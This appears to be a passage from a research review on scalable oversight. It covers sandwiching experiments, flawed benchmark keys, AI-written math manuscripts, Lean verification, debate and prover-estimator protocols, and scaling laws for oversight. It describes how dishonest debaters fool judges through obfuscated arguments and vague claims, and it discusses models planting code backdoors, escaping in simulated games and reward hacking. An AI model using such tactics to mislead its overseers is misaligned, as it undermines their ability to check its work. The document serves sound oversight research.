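An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the outcome at the end. In this experiment, existing answer keys replaced the experts.

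One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many specialist subjects. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. The difficulty was therefore a lack of knowledge in the first group and a lack of time in the second. Both groups could question a chat model in any way they liked.

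| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. The typical gain over people alone was 28 points for participants with the stories and 18 for those with the exam questions. The tasks and participants differed, so the comparison is loose, but the participants' notes suggest an explanation for the larger gain on the stories. Participants with a story asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it up in the text. Those with an exam question had no text to search, so they could only rephrase the question and check whether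 the model contradicted itself.

Participants also became overconfident. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 exam questions, but was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

The experiment was small, with results from only four people per task. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, so the researchers excluded a fifth member of each group who did better alone than the model did (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). But these two were the closest the study had to experts, and excluding them makes it harder to tell whether the model helps people like them. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody could tell them in real oversight. This feedback seems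 to have had little effect, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants may have done well on the exam by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the others, rather than by cross-examining the model. If cross-examination explained their success, longer conversations should have gone with better answers, but participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

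The published scores allow a rough check of this idea. Let k be the share of questions that a person knows, and m the model's accuracy. If people guess among four options when they don't know, a score of 57.2% without help implies that k is about 43%. If they then follow the model on everything else, and the model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't, their score will be

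k + (1 − k) × m

With the model's plain accuracy, which was also 57.2%, the rule would give 75.6%, close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%. With the model's best accuracy of 65.6%, it would give 80.4%. So people could have achieved the whole improvement without judging any of the model's arguments.

That does not prove they did so. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, which could explain the extra messages. The calculation also assumes that people can tell when they know an answer. For the stories, where participants could check the model's claims against the text, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

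If this explanation is right, the benefit would shrink as models improve. Under this rule, a person's advantage over the model is k × (1 − m). With k at 43%, the advantage is about 18 points when the model scores 57.2% and about 4 points when it scores 90%. It disappears once the model can answer every question the person can. Recchia and colleagues chose their questions partly to prevent this strategy from working, which may be why their assisted participants did worse than the model alone.

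A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, fits this pattern. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Where people were better than the AI, combining them usually beat both, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually made its results worse. The losses were in decision-making tasks, which include judging an answer, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

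### How much professional experience helps

Most of these participants were not specialists in the subjects they judged. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, in which people researched GPT-4's answers online, 16 of the 116 participants reported professional experience in medicine and ten reported experience in law. These figures include the ten participants who worked without the model. Neither kind of experience significantly predicted how much probability people assigned to the correct answer.

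This is only a hint that experience may not protect people. The analysis pooled questions on surgery, law and the invented language, so results on the other questions could have hidden a doctor's advantage on the surgical ones. The analysis also counted being a student as experience.

A better trial would give surgeons surgical questions and lawyers legal ones, and would include some model answers with errors that specialists could detect. It would also compare the assisted specialists with the model alone, to show whether the specialists overrule it mostly when it is right.

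### When the experts' answer key is wrong

Bowman and colleagues could measure success because they had answer keys, and McAleese and colleagues because they had tests. People write these answer keys and tests, and they make mistakes in the hardest cases.

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, written by mathematicians and used to test AI models. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before the correction, a person checking a model's answer to a faulty problem against the key could have marked a correct answer as wrong.

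Experts have also misjudged programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software tasks that developers had screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the set. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate among the audited tasks is so high partly because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions make models fail more often.

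Choosing hard cases can therefore concentrate errors in the standard. The competition experiment might have had the opposite error, with tests passing wrong solutions. Suppose ChatGPT solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests mistakenly pass one wrong solution in 1,000. About half of the passing solutions would then be wrong. A trainer who found no reason to prefer either of two solutions might have been right, but would still have scored no better than chance. McAleese and colleagues do not report checking the passing solutions for this error, so it is only a possibility. It would be most likely on the hardest problems, where the researchers had to sample the most solutions.

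A critic can help here by explaining why an answer that disagrees with the answer key might be correct, which gives the key's author a specific claim to check. It is also worth rechecking the key when several models give the same "wrong" answer. But models share many errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chat service.

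Humans cannot check results at that speed. According to IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, experts typically need months or even years to review a major result. If one mathematician spent only a month on each manuscript, the whole set would take 60 years. McAleese and colleagues suspected that in their small experiment far more effort went into finding answers than into criticising them, and the same imbalance appears here on a much larger scale.

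Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October, a day after their release. It also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

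Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only what people found in the first few days, when nobody could have read more than a fraction of the material. Leech and colleagues also point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, so a revised manuscript may still have a sound result.

The risk is harder to judge when manuscripts depend on each other. One of the most striking claims is that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of them confirmed. An expert who found no mistake in the 62 pages would therefore still not know whether to believe the conclusion. If each of the three proofs independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance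 that all three were right would be only about 86%.

Even specialists can't understand some of the writing. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Rejecting it would be reasonable for an editor, but it wouldn't show that the proof is wrong. A critic might help by explaining the argument, though the reader would then have to check that the explanation matches the proof.

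The ACS article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about at least one of the prominent results, called it "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't name the result, so readers can't tell whether the model had found a real flaw or dismissed a correct proof that it couldn't follow. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public and was judging work by a newer and presumably stronger model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the newer model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so for the others, human and AI critics have little to examine besides the finished text.

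### What a proof checker settles

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments, so nobody has to check the steps of those proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already verified. It would reject a proof with a sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts if the error broke the argument. According to IBTimes, OpenAI itself says that proofs without such a check may contain errors.

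Formal verification removes the shortage of time and the need for specialist knowledge to check the steps of the proof. It is also getting faster. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

Someone must still decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the statement that for every number x there is a number y such that x / y = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic, where x / y is 0 only if x is 0. But it is easy to prove in Lean's standard mathematical library, which defines division by zero as 0, so choosing y = 0 always works. The computer is right to accept the proof, but most readers would think it had proved a different theorem. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem because they let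 an author prove anything about objects that can't exist.

By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements will be harder to confirm than others. One manuscript concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and claims to rule out zeros in a region where nobody could before. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines, which an expert can read carefully, and uses the library's existing definition of the function. Leech and colleagues therefore see little room for trickery, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the computer's check. Confirming a match is harder when a problem involves objects that the library doesn't contain, because the author has to write new definitions and a reader has to check each one.

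A critic can help here by translating each definition back into ordinary language and testing it on small or extreme cases, such as y = 0. The expert can confirm a mismatch by looking at a single example. But if the critic reports no mismatch, the expert still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the problem, and a model that misread the problem when formalising it may misread it again as a critic.

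The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified had the same weakness. Even when a computer applies a standard perfectly, a person still has to make sure the standard is right.

Formal proof also does not show that a result is worth having. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, suggests that mathematicians may increasingly spend their time setting research directions and judging the depth and significance of ideas. Mathematicians can agree on every step of a proof and still disagree about the result's significance, so there is no reference answer for checking a critic's opinion of that significance.

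### Judges who had already worked on the question

Experts judge answers much better when they have done much of the work beforehand. In early 2026, mathematicians organised First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions they kept secret until the end, as Scientific American reported. When the organisers tried the problems on publicly available models, they got confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. The reviewers had few proofs to read and a known solution to compare with each one.

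Even so, judging took time. OpenAI also entered, using unreleased models. Mathematicians soon identified possible holes in at least one of the six solutions at issue, but The Sociable reported that the final verdict would have to wait for formal peer review.

Experts can also check AI work without a known solution when they concentrate on one result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that outside mathematicians had checked a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. This is OpenAI's own claim, and the company had recently been criticized for overstating what GPT-5 had done on other Erdős problems. Still, a group of specialists examining the same proof is far better placed to judge the work than the few people who might each open one of 722 manuscripts.

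Perhaps the people best prepared to judge an AI's research are those whose own research question it has tried to answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

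Open-ended research has no answer key, so the verdicts rest on the authors' judgment. They were well qualified, because they knew the question thoroughly and had already learned which approaches work and which results would be interesting. They may also have favoured their own approach over an unfamiliar one, but two papers are too few to tell. An AI critic could save such judges some time by pointing out a faulty experiment, but it could add much less to their knowledge of the question. Experts like these exist only for questions that somebody has already studied closely, but developers also want to use AI on questions that nobody has studied.

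## Whether more rounds of critique or debate can settle a hard case

CriticGPT writes one critique and stops, so a trainer who doesn't understand a claim can't ask about it, and nobody defends the answer against false claims. McAleese and colleagues warn that a single step of critique may be much weaker than having models explain problems over several steps. Two proposals from 2018 add such steps: recursive reward modelling, in which models help people judge critiques as well as answers, and debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

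### Critiques of critiques

If a trainer can't tell whether CriticGPT's complaint about the name "Crypto" is valid, a second critic could review it and point out that the standard package installs under that name on purpose. The developers would train the second critic on human ratings too, and if the raters found that job too hard, a third critic could help them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents reliable, describes recursive reward modelling as a hierarchy of reward models that supervise one another and ultimately rest on human judgment.

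Extra rounds of critique can settle a hard case only if each round gives people an easier question. It is hard to decide whether a long program is correct, easier to decide whether one complaint about it is valid, and easier still to look up the name a package installs under. But a critique can also raise a harder question than the answer did, such as when a complaint about one line depends on how an obscure library behaves under heavy load.

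Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that the method still needs correct labels at the lowest level and that errors may spread from there. Models that share blind spots could also repeat the same mistake at every level.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults a critique reports in a proof exist, resembles one extra level of critique. It improved the critiques, at least by its own grades. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know when a further level becomes worthwhile, or whether critique can be used effectively in this way at all.

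### How debate narrows a question

In a debate, the two models answer each other, whereas raters in the DeepMind experiment read one case for each side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only the version, which requires no understanding of the rest of the program.

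Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. The opponent says which half contains the error, then keeps halving what remains until, after ten choices, a single step is left. The judge checks only that step, rejecting the argument if it is false and ruling against the opponent if it is sound. Developers would train models to win such debates, so training should favour honesty if lies are easier to refute than true claims.

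Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved a mathematical version of this. Their judge can solve only problems that take polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If both sides play perfectly, debate lets this judge decide any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an extremely long time to solve directly. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the false step.

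*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges, on questions that included physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and continue with one disputed claim. Others used vague words and chose the meaning later, so the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under dispute, and show the judge any contradictions.

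A debater could also make only true claims that together gave a false impression. Dispersed errors pose the same danger, because each passage looks fine by itself. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer, as well as the claims themselves. These repairs count in favour of debate, because a single critique has no comparable way to expose evasion. But the researchers also found a problem they couldn't repair.

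### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call this problem obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build one without knowing where its error is:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
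4. Defend the claim in the same way, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will probably be false, and the debater defending it can use them as support. The honest debater may know from a different line of reasoning that the answer is wrong, but that reasoning doesn't show which claims are false.

For example, a computer can quickly prove that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose both debaters have run such a test, but the dishonest one still argues that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and makes the same pair of claims again. To choose the right range every time, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody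 knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

The judge can't easily make up for this by checking steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 of them finds the error only 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 sound steps and a debater who insists an error exists. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it, and the debate would then have saved little work.

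If the judge instead rejects any long argument that the opponent says contains an error nobody can locate, the judge will also reject sound arguments, because a dishonest debater can say the same about them. Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees a long chain of claims that one debater calls reliable and the other doesn't, and can't find a false step. Training with this rule will teach the model to avoid correct answers that need long explanations, but always believing the argument's defender will reward obfuscation.

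Barnes and Christiano admit that the prime-number case might not cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop treating the opponent's silence as evidence. Their physics debates are more worrying, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying and found no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two of them had already reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, and the researchers considered this unreasonable.

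Random checks work better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 20 random checks of a failed argument would find a false step about 88% of the time. The problem is therefore most serious for arguments that are both long and fragile. Its severity also depends on what the debaters know. Barnes and Christiano think that an expert is often justified in being 90% confident but unable to write out an argument a layperson could check, because the confidence rests on experience and intuition. A model may have the same difficulty explaining what it has learned.

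### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. They call the model that defends an answer the prover and its opponent the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely that answer is to be correct.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them, including to combinations of them.
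3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other. The last round uses the person's verdict for the comparison. The prover also gets an initial reward, which is larger on average when the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

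An example with made-up numbers shows why obfuscation stops helping the prover. Suppose one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator rates the answer as certainly wrong and gives each half of the argument a 50% chance of containing the error. Each quarter then has a 25% chance, and after ten halvings each single step has a chance of about 0.1%. These figures are consistent, so the prover can't gain from comparing them. When a person checks the step left after the last halving, it is sound 1,023 times out of 1,024, and the prover gains about 0.001 for having challenged the estimated chance of error as too high. The other time, the step is false and the prover loses about 0.999, so its average gain is zero.

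Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover can earn at least a certain average reward by being honest, however powerful the estimator is, if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. Soundness means that an estimator with moderately more computing power than the prover can keep any prover's average reward down to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of the honest reward. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a prover can't gain by choosing an unstable argument for a false answer.

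### Arguments that are stable and arguments that are not

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To deny this, a dishonest estimator has to cast doubt on many studies at once. Out of 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and at least 100 of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. The estimator therefore has to give the favourable studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong (here ρ is 4). The prover can pick one, have it checked, and expose a large error in the estimator's figure.

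A long proof in which every step is necessary doesn't meet the condition unless ρ is very large. A dishonest estimator can claim that a sound proof of 1,024 steps contains one error and give the same probabilities as in the obfuscated case. The probability for each step is then off by only 0.1 percentage points. When a person checks a step, the honest prover gains about 0.001, while a dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument gains nothing on average. A developer would need on the order of a thousand debates to notice the difference.

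Stability therefore affects the amount of training required as well as the theorem. If a debate has d rounds, the protocol needs roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal, or about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover has to break its argument into only a few parts at a time.

When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety, and think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise claims all being exactly right. For mathematics, they suggest having a computer verify formal proofs and using debate for messier evidence. Formal verification would cover many fragile arguments, but a security analysis of a large program can also depend on every step and may be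 hard to formalise.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on it, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her caution seems right because, although the protocol stops false obfuscated arguments from winning, sound arguments that look the same may also lose. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

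An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake.

### From a theorem to a trained model

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, because its construction requires the correct answers, which developers lack on hard questions. They would have to rely on ordinary training to find a good strategy.

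Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from a Llama model with about one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long stories. Larger language models checked the final claim in place of a person. Guan and Hou updated the estimator more often than the prover, as the theory recommends, but the attempt failed, with the models exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative play.

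Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and they argue that small scale isn't the only cause. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. It does show that a theorem about ideal play doesn't guarantee successful training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related argument that theories of scalable oversight should centre on learning.

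Supporters don't claim that the debate protocol is enough by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what else developers would need to reward the right behaviour. Training would have to explore enough possible strategies, someone would have to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human judgments at the end of the debates would have to be good. Even then, the institute's case covers only low-stakes settings, where a system can make occasional mistakes without causing a disaster.

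### Judges who lack information and judges who lack ability

Whether debate helps a judge seems to depend on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In Khan and colleagues' experiments (2024), the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped weaker judges choose the right answer. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates without hidden information, the judges did not consistently do better than when they answered the questions directly.

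When the judge can't see a text, a debate about it can help simply because the debaters quote it. A trainer reviewing a short program, as in the competition-code experiment, can already see all of it and needs help understanding it. Experiments in which the judge lacks ability rather than access to the text are therefore the better guide to whether debate can settle hard cases.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues tested debate with a judge that sees both the problem and the proposed answer, and whose verdicts are meant to serve as training rewards. They report that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this holds generally, extra rounds may do little when the critic is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

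Carro and colleagues tested people who lacked specialist knowledge, but did not hide a text from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two statements.

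| Judge | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One model arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people after debate was statistically significant, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below 50%, so a debate that only made them unsure of a false belief would have raised their score. The group that questioned a single model started ten points higher and had less room to improve in this way. On a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

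Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. Both already answered most questions correctly, so debate could fix few of their answers and could still turn right ones wrong. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no group procedure significantly helped the model judges. In panels of identical models, a lone dissenter was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

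Debate may be more useful for training a model than for reaching a single verdict, because training against a critic can discourage the model from making errors. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved debaters' accuracy in mathematics by training them with a weaker model as the judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for debate. RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task well. In the experiment, one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. It supports adding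 a critic and a reply during training, but the experiment didn't test whether debate can resolve arguments whose errors neither model can find.

### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

Developers want these methods to keep working as models become more capable than their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the Guard's chance of winning is

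1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for each role in each game, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A gap of 400 points in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

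They then calculated how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 80% of the time all work only 51% of the time, but adding steps narrows the gap each one has to cover. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points with the best number of steps.

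| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the stronger model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites debate as having the highest rate, but that rate, 51.7%, is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, as Engels and colleagues note. Debate appears to do far better than the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

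More encouragingly for debate, stronger judges were more accurate on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judges. If this pattern holds, improving the judge would raise accuracy more than improving the debaters would lower it.

The percentages come from toy games and are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and many of the hidden faults in the code would have been obvious to a person. The escape took place in a story narrated by another model. In the debates, the two sides always opposed each other, although advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge. The nested rates come from combining fitted trends, not from running a whole chain of overseers. The experiment supports the general conclusion that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but it gives little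 evidence of how fast this would happen in real use.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that a large enough gap in ability between the models and the judge undermines debate altogether, because the judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie or to follow a long exchange. It proposes that the models work together to resolve their disagreement, using methods from human mediation, so that the result depends less on a person catching a mistake. But models often make the same errors, and two models that share a false belief may quickly agree on it. Debate can also miss an error that neither side sees, but it gives one side a reason to look for it.
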